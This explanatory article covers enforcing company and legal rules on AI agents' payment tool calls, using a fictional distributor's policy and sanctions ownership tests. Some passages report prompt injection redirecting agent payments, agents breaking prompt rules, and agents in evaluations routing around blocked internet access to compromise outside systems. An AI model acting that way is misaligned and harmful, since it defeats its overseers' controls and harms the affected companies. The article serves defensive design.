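# Executable Policy Constraints for AI Agents: Checking Proposed Actions Against Business Rules, Legal Duties, Approval Limits and Segregation of Duties

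## What it means to check an agent's action against a policy

Companies have written rules about who may commit money, which documents a payment needs, and which steps must be done by different people. Accountants call this system internal control. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines it as the system of rules, processes and procedures that an organization sets up to run efficiently, report accurately and comply with the law. The people who wrote these rules expected clerks and managers to read them and fill the gaps with common sense.

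Software built on language models now does part of the same work. In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced the first live pilot in which AI agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' portals (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). Checking such an agent's action against a policy means having a program compare each proposed operation with the company's rules before the operation takes effect.

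### The path of one payment

An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a payment system, as well as through text. The model cannot run these tools itself. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process. A developer lists the available operations and the format of their inputs. The model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, to run one operation with specific arguments. Ordinary code then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

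A proposed action is a tool call that the agent has issued but that has not yet taken effect. The gate is a component outside the model that intercepts each proposed action.

For example, an agent in an accounts-payable department might read a supplier's invoice for €12,000. The model receives its standing instructions, the text of the invoice and the results of earlier lookups, and it outputs a call such as pay(supplier, amount, invoice), with the supplier's number, the sum and the invoice number filled in. The gate receives this call along with the agent's identity, which comes from the company's login system and not from the model. It then collects facts, which are information it accepts as true, from the company's records. It uses the facts to work out predicates, which are named conditions that are true or false of the action and its circumstances, such as "the supplier is approved".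 Finally, it evaluates the executable constraints, which are the company's rules in a form that a program can evaluate to a definite verdict of allow, refuse or send for approval.

If the verdict is allow, the payment system receives the call unchanged and returns a confirmation to the agent. The payment system can't see the conversation behind the call. If the verdict is refuse, the payment system receives nothing and the agent gets an error message. Ideally, the message names the policy clause that blocked the call, so that the agent can look for a missing document or stop. A call sent for approval waits until a person decides.

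AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial gate of this kind from Amazon's cloud-computing business, and AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how it checks a refund. The gateway receives an identity token for a user named "refund-agent" and a tool call for a refund of $450 on order 12345. It combines them into an authorization request that specifies the user, the operation, the gateway and the arguments. One stored policy permits this user to make refunds below $500, so the answer is ALLOW. The answer is DENY if no permission matches the request or if any prohibition does, even when permissions also match. Because the product can only answer ALLOW or DENY, a company with approval limits needs another component to hold a call while a manager decides.

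Gates differ in what information they use. The refund decision above depends on an identity and the arguments of one call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a research system that also records the messages and tool results that may have influenced the action, because the same email can be harmless or a leak depending on what the agent read before writing it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate of the same name that accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements, so an agent can't create an approval by writing "the manager has approved this".

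### In the prompt, in a second model, or in code

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. The prompt can hold any rule that can be put into words, even a vague one, and the model can use it while planning, which keeps it from proposing many forbidden actions. But a prompt can't guarantee compliance. Palumbo and colleagues class prompt instructions as a best-effort heuristic, and Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of one agent's state-changing calls broke clauses of the airline policy in its prompt (36.8% on a more lenient reading of one clause). The model also receives a fraudster's invoice in the same stream of text as the company's policy, and the invoice may contain instructions of its own.

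A second model can review each action before it runs. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proposes a reviewer that reads the whole conversation whenever the agent tries to change something, marks each requirement as met or not met, and either passes the call or blocks it with a note on the missing step. The reviewer reads the conversation because many rules depend on what people said. For example, the arguments of a booking call do not show whether the customer confirmed the booking after seeing the full summary. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from the reviewer's input, no booking change got through in any of the 104 simulated runs that called for one.

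A reviewing model provides no firm guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, points out that there is no exact specification of which actions such a reviewer will allow after which histories, so there is nothing to prove, and that text written to mislead the agent can mislead the reviewer too. Its error rate may still be low by human standards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial on a coding agent in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the reviewing model blocked 89%, though the company adds that the feature "does not eliminate risk". These results are for shell commands and may not carry over to payments, but a reviewer that misses one case in nine would be a weak safeguard against paying a sanctioned firm.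 Every checked action also needs another model call, and when Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard for comparison, it lengthened the average simulated task by 74%.

Code outside the model always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, and persuasive wording in an invoice can't change that verdict. In NOMOS, the check takes microseconds. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never executes if the policy derives a denial for it, provided two conditions hold. The gate must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect (complete mediation), and the facts the gate receives must be true (faithful observation).

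Both conditions are hard to meet. A flawless gate in front of the payment tool protects very little if the agent can also log in to the bank's website with a stored password. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case of agents using an alternative route. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with no direct route to the internet sent requests through a shared service meant for downloading software packages, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

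Code also works poorly for rules that require judgment. Kang and colleagues argue that guards which check only the arguments of a call cannot establish whether a customer agreed to anything, and that guards which search the conversation for keywords fail when someone phrases the point differently. In their airline tests, a code guard raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts from 46% to 52%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 72% to 58% because the guard blocked too many legitimate changes. Such verdicts, which block an action the written policy permits, are called false refusals.

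Accounts payable rules seem easier to code than airline customer service rules because most of their conditions concern purchase orders, receipts, approvals and dates, which are stored in databases. The three places can also be used together. In FORGE's customer-service tests, the agents kept the written policy in their prompts while the gate enforced a coded version, so the prompt could guide the agents' plans and the gate could block actions that still broke the rules.

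### Four families of rules and one company's policy

Business rules are conditions a company sets for its own work, such as not paying an invoice until the goods have arrived. Legal duties, such as the duty not to pay people under sanctions, come from statutes, regulators or contracts. An approval limit is the largest commitment a person or agent may make without someone else's consent, such as €5,000 for a purchasing clerk.

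Segregation of duties requires different parties to perform certain steps of one process. For example, the employee who enters a new supplier may not approve payments to that supplier, because one person with both powers could invent a supplier and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) raises the same concern about a software agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, because it combines powers under one identity that companies spent decades separating.

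Consider a fictional distributor that has given its accounts-payable work to an agent. Its policy has seven clauses.

- **R1.** Spending up to €5,000 needs no human approval. Spending above that and up to €50,000 needs a budget manager, and anything larger also needs the finance director.
- **R2.** Nobody may split related purchases to avoid a limit.
- **R3.** Whoever creates or changes a supplier record may not approve a payment to that supplier.
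- **R4.** The company pays no invoice without a matching purchase order and delivery receipt.
- **R5.** The company pays undisputed invoices within 30 days of receipt, as supplier contracts require.
- **R6.** No payment goes to a sanctioned person.
- **R7.** Before changing a supplier's bank details, staff take reasonable steps to confirm that the request is genuine.

R1 sets approval limits and R2 protects them. R3 requires segregation of duties, R4 and R7 are business rules, and R5 and R6 are legal duties, one from contract and the other from public law. R5 and R7 will be particularly hard to program. R5 is an obligation, which requires something to happen by a deadline, whereas a gate is built to stop things from happening. R7 contains an open-textured term, "reasonable", and applying it to new cases takes judgment.

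### The €12,000 invoice under the seven clauses

When the agent issues its call to pay the €12,000 invoice, six of the seven clauses bear on the payment directly.

| Clause | Bearing on this payment | Facts the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Applies: the sum lies between €5,000 and €50,000 | The invoice total; any approval by a budget manager |
| R2 | Applies: the invoice may be part of a larger purchase | Other orders and invoices, and whether they belong together |
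| R3 | Applies to whoever approves | Everyone who created or changed the supplier record; the approver's identity |
| R4 | Applies | The purchase order and delivery receipt, with goods, quantities and prices |
| R5 | Applies: it limits how long payment can wait | The date of receipt; whether anyone disputes the invoice |
| R6 | Applies | Who the supplier is; the current sanctions lists |
| R7 | Applies only to a change of bank details | For an earlier change: what staff did to confirm the request |

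The call contains only a supplier, a sum and an invoice number. The rest of the information in the right-hand column has to come from other sources, and the gate has to compare even the sum with the invoice. Without the invoice number, the gate could not find the documents for R4.

If the documents match, the supplier is on no sanctions list, no related purchases exist and no budget manager has approved yet, the verdict is to send the call for approval. R3 then excludes any budget manager who corrected this supplier's address last month. The 30-day limit in R5 keeps running while the call awaits approval. If the invoice arrived 27 days ago, waiting for a manager on a week's leave puts the company in breach of contract, even though the gate returned the right verdict. If the agent overlooks the invoice, it issues no call for the gate to evaluate, and the company violates R5 without any refusal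 in the logs.

R2 becomes relevant if the invoice is instead one of five, each for €12,000, for a single set of warehouse racking. Each invoice alone needs only a budget manager's approval, but together they come to €60,000, which also needs the finance director's. A gate that evaluates one call at a time will never refer them to the finance director.

### Where the idea comes from

The clauses are old. Accountants have long had the payables system compare the purchase order, the receiving record and the supplier's invoice before anyone authorizes payment, which is R4 almost word for word. They have also long assigned authorization, custody of assets and record-keeping to different people.

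The gate comes from computer security. An operating system treats every program as untrusted and passes its requests through a reference monitor, a component that permits or rejects each one according to a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the language model the same way and giving it only the permissions its task needs, a principle called least privilege. The paper explains that this is awkward to apply to agents because an agent's task changes with the conversation, so its developer can't list its permissions in advance as they could for a phone app that does a fixed set of things.

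Business-rule engines, the third ancestor, grew out of the expert systems of the 1980s. They keep a company's if-then rules separate from the application that uses them, so a bank can change a lending condition without rewriting its loan software. AWS promotes its gate as offering the same advantage, with compliance teams able to set rules without touching the agent's code.

### Encoded and meant

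A gate enforces a rule as it was encoded, which may differ from the rule that was intended. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy it gives to enforce this permits a refund only when the amount is less than 500. The gate will therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Someone encoding R1's "up to €5,000" could easily make the same mistake.

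Wrongly allowing an action does more harm than wrongly refusing one. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on simulated banking tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The policy allowed payments only to parties whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. The gate refused every call that targeted the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent redirected the planted payment to someone already in the history, and the gate allowed it because the policy permitted such payments, although nobody had intended it to.

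Palumbo and colleagues note that if a policy omits a condition, run-time enforcement cannot recover the missing intent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists verifying that policies match what people intended as an open research problem. For example, if the distributor encodes "reasonable steps" in R7 as "someone has logged a confirming phone call", a call to the number printed on the fraudster's own letter satisfies the constraint.

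## Turning a policy document into a list of testable rules

Before anyone can program a gate, someone has to decide what each sentence of the policy requires. They record these decisions in a rule register, a table with one row per rule. The policy's owners can read the register, and a developer can program from it. A rule is testable if two people applying it to the same facts would reach the same verdict.

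People often disagree when they apply a whole policy at once. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators judged whether customer-service agents had complied with a written policy and agreed only 65% to 74% of the time. Their labels converged when they were asked only about outcomes. The study recommends turning each clause into a predicate that a program can check against single events, and separating out the parts that remain open to interpretation.

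### Collecting and splitting the text

Applying the distributor's seven clauses also requires the list of budget managers, the supplier contracts behind R5, the sanctions rules behind R6 and the payment system's settings. The settings matter because the software's behavior sometimes resolves a question that the written policy leaves open. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found an example in τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark's retail policy lets an agent modify an order once but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. This ambiguity never affected a result because the tools blocked further changes.

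Next, the reviewer removes text that states no rule. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), which derives software requirements from regulations, leaves out recitals, the opening passages that explain a law's purpose. There can be a lot of such text. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 software projects keep for coding agents and found that 36% of the 2,116 statements were descriptions. A description may still define a word that a rule uses, so the reviewer should keep definitions and link them to the rules that depend on them.

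The reviewer then splits the remaining sentences until each has one condition and one consequence. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them. That sentence becomes two rules, each naming the nurses and the prescriptions so that it can stand alone. Similarly, R1 becomes three rules, one for each band of spending. R4 becomes two, because different people deal with a missing purchase order and a missing delivery receipt.

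Each rule must include its exceptions. Without the word "undisputed", R5 would require the company to pay invoices it is contesting.

### Labeling each rule

Each rule gets one of six labels. A prohibition forbids an action (R6), and a precondition requires something to be true before an action (R4). An obligation requires an action, in R5's case by a deadline. A permission allows an action (the lowest band of R1), a definition fixes the meaning of a word, and a standard of judgment sets a test that someone has to apply case by case (R7). The distributor's policy contains no definitions, which is one reason it leaves so many questions open.

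Labeling a rule a prohibition or a precondition affects what happens when a fact is missing. In the rule format of Yu and colleagues, a prohibition blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a precondition blocks it until its predicate is true. Suppose the sanctions list fails to load. If R6 is a prohibition with the predicate "the supplier is on the list", the gate finds no match and lets the payment through. If the reviewer restates R6 as the precondition "a completed search found no match", the gate blocks the payment until the search works.

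Some clauses are easy to mislabel. *From Regulation to Requirements* lists three recurring problems: permissions, exceptions, and clauses without a modal verb such as "must". R5 has no "must", so a developer could mistake it for a description of the company's normal practice. The lowest band of R1 is a permission. It only removes the need for human approval of payments up to €5,000, but a developer might read it as clearing all of those payments. The gate in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake because no permission can override an unmet requirement. Such a gate would still block a €3,000 invoice without a delivery receipt.

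### The register for R1 to R7

For each rule, the reviewer records who must follow it, the action, the condition, any exception, the data source and the owner, who has authority to decide what the rule means. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's software fills in a similar form. If it can't identify who acts, what they do or what they do it to, it stops and reports the gap to the policy administrator. It accepted 389 of 485 access-control statements as clear enough to encode. The reviewer should also copy the original sentence word for word into each row, as Yu and colleagues' rules do. In the table below, clause numbers replace those sentences.

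| Rule | Label | Who must follow it | Action and condition | Exception | Data source | Owner | Checkable by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1a | Permission | Agent, staff | Spend up to €5,000 without human approval | None stated | Order or invoice total | Finance director | Fully |
| R1b | Precondition | Agent, staff | Spend over €5,000 and up to €50,000: a budget manager has approved | None stated | Total; approval record | Finance director | Fully |
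| R1c | Precondition | Agent, staff | Spend over €50,000: a budget manager and the finance director have approved | None stated | Total; approval record | Finance director | Fully |
| R2 | Prohibition | Agent, staff | Split related purchases to avoid a limit | None stated | Order and invoice history | Finance director | Partly |
| R3 | Prohibition | Anyone who created or changed the supplier record | Approve a payment to that supplier | None stated | Record's change history; approver's login | Financial controller | Fully |
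| R4a | Precondition | Agent, staff | Pay an invoice: a purchase order matches | None stated | Purchase orders | Head of purchasing | Fully |
| R4b | Precondition | Agent, staff | Pay an invoice: a delivery receipt matches | None stated | Warehouse receipts | Head of purchasing | Fully |
| R5 | Obligation | The company | Pay within 30 days of receiving the invoice | Disputed invoices | Date of receipt; dispute log | Accounts-payable manager | Partly |
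| R6 | Prohibition, restated as a precondition | The company | Pay a supplier: a completed search found no sanctions match | None stated | Supplier's identity; sanctions lists | Compliance officer | Partly |
| R7 | Standard of judgment | Staff | Change bank details: staff have taken reasonable steps to confirm the request | None stated | Notes of what staff did | Accounts-payable manager | Not at all |

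R2, R5 and R6 are each "Partly" testable for a different reason. For R2, a program can add up a supplier's orders, but it can't determine whether someone split them to avoid a limit. For R5, it can count days and raise an alarm, but it can detect a dispute only if somebody logs one. For R6, it can compare names, but a person has to decide whether a near match is the same individual.

### Questions the text leaves open

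"Fully" in the table applies only if someone has settled what the words mean. Cao offers four tests for finding unsettled points. The scope test checks whether a clause covers a given situation, and the boundary test checks edge cases. The composition test checks whether clauses work together, and the assumption test checks for ideas the text relies on but never states. Applying these tests to the distributor's policy raises questions such as these.

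| Question | Test | What depends on the answer | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does €5,000 include tax? | Boundary | An order of €4,500 plus 21% tax comes to €5,445 | Finance director |
| When has the company "received" an invoice? | Assumption | An invoice emailed on March 1 and entered on March 6 falls due on March 31 or April 5 | Legal counsel, from the supplier contract |
| What makes purchases "related"? | Assumption | Whether five invoices for racking count as one purchase | Finance director |
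| Does R4 cover rent, which has no delivery receipt? | Scope | Whether the gate refuses every rent payment | Head of purchasing |
| Does "staff" in R7 include the agent? | Scope | Whether the agent may confirm a request itself | Accounts-payable manager |
| What happens if the 30 days run out before a manager approves? | Composition | Whether the company breaks R1 or R5 | Finance director and legal counsel |

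Cao found 17 such gaps in τ²-bench's airline and retail policies by reading the text alone. Five of them later showed up in the behavior of three models, affecting seven of the 50 airline tasks. For example, the airline policy forbids changing basic-economy flights but lets any customer change cabin, and it does not specify whether an agent may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts at the seven tasks and 64.5% of attempts at the others, though the difference was only about five points for the other two models.

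The rule's owner should answer each question in the policy itself. Cao reports that the maintainers of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, handled the cabin question by editing individual tasks and ended up with opposite answers in two tasks governed by the same clause. A developer who settles such questions privately in code risks the same inconsistency.

### How much of a policy a machine can check

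According to the register, a program can fully check three of the distributor's seven clauses and partly check three more, but it cannot check the remaining one. Researchers have measured the share of checkable clauses in other kinds of policy, and it varies greatly with the definition of "checkable".

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined policies for customer-service agents, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. For each sentence that put a requirement on the agent, they judged whether ordinary code could enforce it, for instance by comparing a call with a database or requiring the user to confirm. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 in customer service, 17 of 18 in the car and 34 of 57 in medical records. All but five of these needed only simple checks, and one of the researchers programmed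 checks for all 93.

The other 33 requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense, such as recognizing when a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Hong and colleagues regard the share they report as a lower bound, since other kinds of check may exist. However, a language model wrote the medical policy, so that part of the result may not apply to rules that hospitals actually use.

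Kang and colleagues got a much lower figure for τ²-bench's airline policy because they counted only the requirements that a program could check from the arguments of the call. They split the policy by hand into 43 requirements and found that 14 (33%) qualified. The other 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. By their labels, ten of the 29 needed only a lookup, so a gate with access to the reservation database could check 24 of the 43, or 56%. A company can often raise this share by giving the gate more data.

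Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules for coding agents, taken from documents that real projects use. Of these, 83% concerned something a machine could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only 26.4% of the observable rules, or about 22% of the total, included everything a check would need. Most of the other observable rules relied on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". R1 has the same problem, since a program cannot identify "a budget manager" without a list of names.

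None of these studies covered finance policies. Benchmark policies also tend to be cleaner than real ones. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on a real retailer's policy documents, reports a reading-difficulty score of 11.89 for its policy, compared with 7.94 to 9.55 for earlier benchmarks. The shares that Hong and colleagues and Kang and colleagues found may therefore be optimistic for a company working from its own documents.

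### What to do with a clause no program can check

When a program can't test a clause, the company can replace it with a stricter rule that a program can test, send each case to a person, or leave the clause out of the checks and say so.

A stricter rule of this kind is called a proxy. For R7, the proxy might require an employee to have phoned the number that was in the supplier's record before the request arrived, and to have logged the call. That way, a fraudster can't supply the number.

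Stricter rules can cause false refusals, for example when a genuine supplier has moved and its old number no longer works. Sankar and colleagues provide a rough measure. Two of their 45 rules were stricter than the written policy, and those two alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped. Some of the 164 may also have broken the written policy, so the extra strictness caused at most about 9.6% of the stops.

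A proxy can also be too loose, since an employee can make the phone call carelessly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for machine-checked legal instruments, suggests keeping the original clause in force alongside the measurable one. The gate would then check that the call was made, and the original "reasonable steps" clause would still require staff to look further if the person on the phone seemed unsure.

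Sending cases to a person keeps the judgment the clause calls for, but it takes time. If the distributor gets 40 requests a month to change bank details and each takes 15 minutes, that is ten hours of work a month, and the company may be late paying invoices that await the new details.

The gate also has to identify which cases to send. This is easy for R7 because changing bank details is a separate operation, but it is harder when nothing in the call shows that judgment is needed. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built checks for an in-car assistant and found that code could confirm that the assistant had asked the driver a question and received a yes, but could not determine whether it should have asked.

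Leaving a clause outside the gate takes the least work to build and causes no false refusals, but it lets violations through. Sankar and colleagues encoded only the parts of each policy that tools could enforce. A language model judge later flagged 88 simulated conversations in which the gate had approved every call that ran. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the researchers had not encoded.

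Leaving out a rule's condition does more harm if nobody records the omission. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes loading 715 permissions into an engine that can't check conditions such as whether registration has closed. Of the 715 permissions, 98 (13.7%) had a condition, and loading them without it gave people more access than the policy allowed. A second version therefore kept the 98 out of the engine and listed each one, with its condition and original sentence, for another program to check.

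For R7, the distributor could use the phone-call proxy for ordinary requests and refer a request to the accounts-payable manager when the old phone number doesn't work.

### Checking that the register is complete

A reviewer can't prove that a register of rules is equivalent to the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the rules would have to match the policy text on every decision in every state the system can reach, and that ambiguous text doesn't always determine the right decision.

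The reviewer can still check the rule list and the source documents against each other in both directions. Palumbo and colleagues distinguish coverage (every relevant requirement in the text has a rule) from faithfulness (every rule is justified by a requirement in the text). To check coverage, the reviewer marks each sentence of the source documents with a row number from the list or a reason for leaving it out. To check faithfulness, the reviewer finds the source sentence for each row and compares the numbers as well as the words.

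Kang and colleagues did both for a checklist that a language model had written from the airline policy. The checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and it missed one, a ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. Two of the checklist's 48 items had no basis in the policy. The checklist also listed three free bags instead of the four the policy allows.

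Neither comparison will reveal an action that the policy never mentions. To find such actions, the reviewer goes through the agent's tools and checks that a row governs every operation that changes something. For example, the distributor's agent might be able to merge duplicate supplier records, which no clause mentions. The financial controller would then have to decide whether a merge counts as a change under R3, and the accounts-payable manager whether R7 applies when the merged record keeps the newer bank details.

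## Encoding legal duties

When the distributor's own policy leaves a question open, the rule's owner can answer it and rewrite the clause, but nobody at the distributor can do that for a statute. A regulator explains the law in guidance, and a court may decide what it meant years after the company made a payment. The company still has to act in the meantime, and good faith may not protect it. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) explains that UK authorities can take action over a breach of financial sanctions even if the firm neither knew of the breach nor had reason to suspect one.

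One legal duty can also depend on many texts. R6, which forbids paying a sanctioned person, is seven words long, but working out who is sanctioned may require a list of names, a regulation and its schedules, official guidance and several court judgments, in each country whose law applies.

### Words with unclear edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the basic problem in 1958, using a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car. It may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the matter. Hart later called this feature of general words their open texture. Lon Fuller replied that even a clear case depends on the rule's purpose. If veterans wanted to mount a working military truck in the park as a memorial, the truck would be a vehicle, but the people who made the rule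 probably didn't have memorials in mind.

A developer could encode "vehicle" as "anything with wheels and a motor". The program would then return a definite answer for every object, and it would ban electric wheelchairs.

Legislators sometimes leave terms imprecise on purpose. UK sanctions cover companies that a sanctioned person controls, and HM Treasury explains that the control test is broad so that people can't escape it with complicated ownership arrangements. A precise definition would show them what to avoid.

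A gate can handle an open-textured term by giving its predicate three values instead of two. The developer encodes some conditions that clearly satisfy the term and some that clearly fail it, and everything else counts as undetermined and goes to a person. For "reasonable steps" in R7, the distributor might refine its phone-call proxy into these conditions:

- **Refuse** if nobody contacted the supplier, or if staff used only contact details from the request itself.
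- **Allow** if an employee phoned the number already on file, a known contact confirmed the change, and the company owes the supplier less than €5,000.
- **Send for approval** in every other case.

This limits the damage from a bad definition, but someone still has to decide which cases are clear, and new circumstances can make a clear case doubtful. A phone call is probably enough for a stationery supplier, but it may not be a week after the supplier announces that criminals have taken over its phone system. Even then, the conditions above would allow the change if the company owed €4,000.

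The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces UK financial sanctions, offers a rough parallel because it also has to judge whether firms took enough care. According to HSF Kramer's *OFSI updates its enforcement guidance regarding ownership and control by sanctioned persons* (2023), OFSI considers whether a firm's checks suited the degree of risk and the nature of the transaction. It expects evidence of a decision-making process, usually based on an internal policy, and accepts that no single approach fits every case. For R7, the distributor could similarly require staff to record the risk they saw, the steps they chose and their reasons. The gate can then check that the record exists, but not whether the reasons are good.

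### Exceptions that defeat a general rule

Laws often state a general rule with exceptions. For example, UK sanctions law forbids making funds available to a designated person (someone on the government's sanctions list), but an exception in the regulations or a license from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) can permit a particular payment.

If a developer encodes the prohibition and the license as two ordinary if-then rules, they contradict each other whenever a supplier is both sanctioned and licensed. Writing every exception into the prohibition avoids the contradiction, but then each new exception means rewriting the general rule. Defeasible rules solve this. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it:

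```
r1: the supplier is sanctioned            => refuse under R6
r2: a valid license covers this payment   => do not refuse under R6
r2 defeats r1
```

Adding another exception takes one more rule and one more statement of what it defeats, while r1 still follows the structure of the law. An exception can have its own exceptions, such as a license condition that the company has failed to meet. In this example, r2 removes only the refusal under R6, so the payment still needs a delivery receipt under R4.

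If the gate finds no license, r1 still applies, even though the gate hasn't proved that none exists. Logic programmers call this negation as failure, meaning that the program treats a statement as false when it can't establish that it is true. This is safe for licenses, because a missing record leads to a refusal, but not for the sanctions match itself, so the register restates R6 as a precondition.

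Defeasible rules don't help when lawyers don't know whether a rule can be defeated. 3VB (2026), a set of London barristers' chambers, gives an example from UK sanctions law. A company mostly owned by a designated person might be able to escape sanctions by showing that the owner doesn't actually control it. A similar provision in EU law creates a presumption that a company can rebut, and 3VB thinks that UK courts may well adopt the same approach. But no court has confirmed this, and the UK regulation refers to "ownership or control", which suggests that ownership is enough. A developer has to encode the ownership rule as either absolute or defeasible, without settled authority for either. The cautious choice is to treat it as absolute and let the compliance officer consider any evidence that the owner lacks control.

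### Rules of different rank

Two rules can also conflict when neither is an exception to the other. Suppose the €12,000 invoice is 29 days old and the government added the supplier to its sanctions list this morning. R5 requires payment by tomorrow, but R6 forbids it.

Lawyers usually resolve such conflicts with three maxims: a higher-ranking rule overrides a lower one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. A program can represent the first maxim as an ordering, with statutes above regulations, regulations above contracts, and contracts above company policy. R6 comes from public law and R5 from a contract, so R6 overrides R5 and the gate blocks the action. The ordering also prevents a budget manager's approval under R1 from authorizing a payment that R6 forbids.

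The maxims for resolving conflicts between laws can give conflicting results. If an old, specific regulation conflicts with a new, general one of the same rank, the old regulation prevails under the maxim that favors specific rules, and the new one prevails under the maxim that favors later rules. A developer who decides which regulation takes priority is making a legal judgment, even if no lawyer has reviewed it.

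Ranking the rules also doesn't settle the consequences of following the stronger one. The supplier may still claim damages for late payment. Section 44 of the UK's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 protects a company from civil liability if it withheld the money in the reasonable belief that it was complying with sanctions regulations. "Reasonable" is another open-textured term, so the company should keep the evidence for refusing payment as well as the decision itself.

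### One supplier under US and UK law

The distributor may have to follow several countries' sanctions at once. OFSI's *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs* explain that UK sanctions bind everyone in the UK and UK persons anywhere in the world, and that a transaction cleared through UK services may also have enough connection to the UK for the sanctions to apply. US rules can apply to a European company that pays in dollars through a US bank.

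Suppose the distributor wants to pay a supplier that is not on any sanctions list. A holding company owns exactly 50% of the supplier. Anna owns 30% of the holding company and Boris owns 25%, and both are on the US sanctions list.

The US rule comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces most US financial sanctions. An entity is blocked, meaning that Americans must freeze its property and may not deal with it, if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. As a formula:

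> An entity is blocked if its name is on the list, or if blocked owners together own at least 50% of it.

Because the definition refers to itself, the program starts with the names on the list, finds the entities in which they hold at least 50%, adds those entities to the set of blocked owners, and repeats until it finds no more. The procedure ends even when companies own shares in one another.

In the first round, Anna's 30% and Boris's 25% total 55%, so the holding company is blocked. In the second round, the holding company is treated as a blocked owner and its whole 50% stake in the supplier counts, so the supplier is blocked too and the gate must refuse the payment.

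The US rule does not multiply percentages along the ownership chain. Multiplying them gives sanctioned people's economic interest in the supplier, 55% × 50% = 27.5%, which is below the limit, so a gate that used this figure would wrongly release the payment. A small change in ownership can also change the result. If Anna sold six percentage points to an unsanctioned buyer, the total would fall to 49% and neither company would be blocked under this rule.

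The result is different under UK law, assuming Anna and Boris are also on the UK list. Under regulation 7 of the Russia sanctions regulations, a person owns or controls a company if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the person holds more than 50% of the company's shares or voting rights, or has the right to appoint or remove most of its board. OFSI doesn't add up different people's holdings unless, for example, they have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights.

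| Question | US rule | UK rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do Anna and Boris own the holding company? | Yes: 30% + 25% = 55% | No: neither holds more than 50% |
| Does the holding company's 50% stake reach the threshold? | Yes: the threshold is 50% or more | No: the threshold is more than 50%, even if the holding company were itself on the list |
| Is control without ownership enough? | No | Yes |

It is easy to confuse "50% or more" with "more than 50%". Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* gives the threshold as "more than 50%" for both the US and the UK, so a developer who relied on it would wrongly let a half-owned supplier through the US check. The UK rule may also change. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reported in August 2026 that the government was considering both "50% or more" and adding holdings together. The EU already adds holdings together, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*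 (2026), so Anna and Boris's combined 55% would reach its ownership threshold.

The UK's second condition is met if it is reasonable to expect that a designated person could, if they chose, get the company's affairs run as they wish. HM Treasury gives the example of a founder who transfers every share to three associates and resigns as director, but can still replace most of the board at any time under an earlier deed. The founder has never used this power since being sanctioned, but the test is about what the founder could do. A program could catch this case if it had the deed, since a right to replace most of the board also seems to meet the first condition, but public filings wouldn't show the deed. Influence through family or friendship is even harder to detect, because there may be no document.

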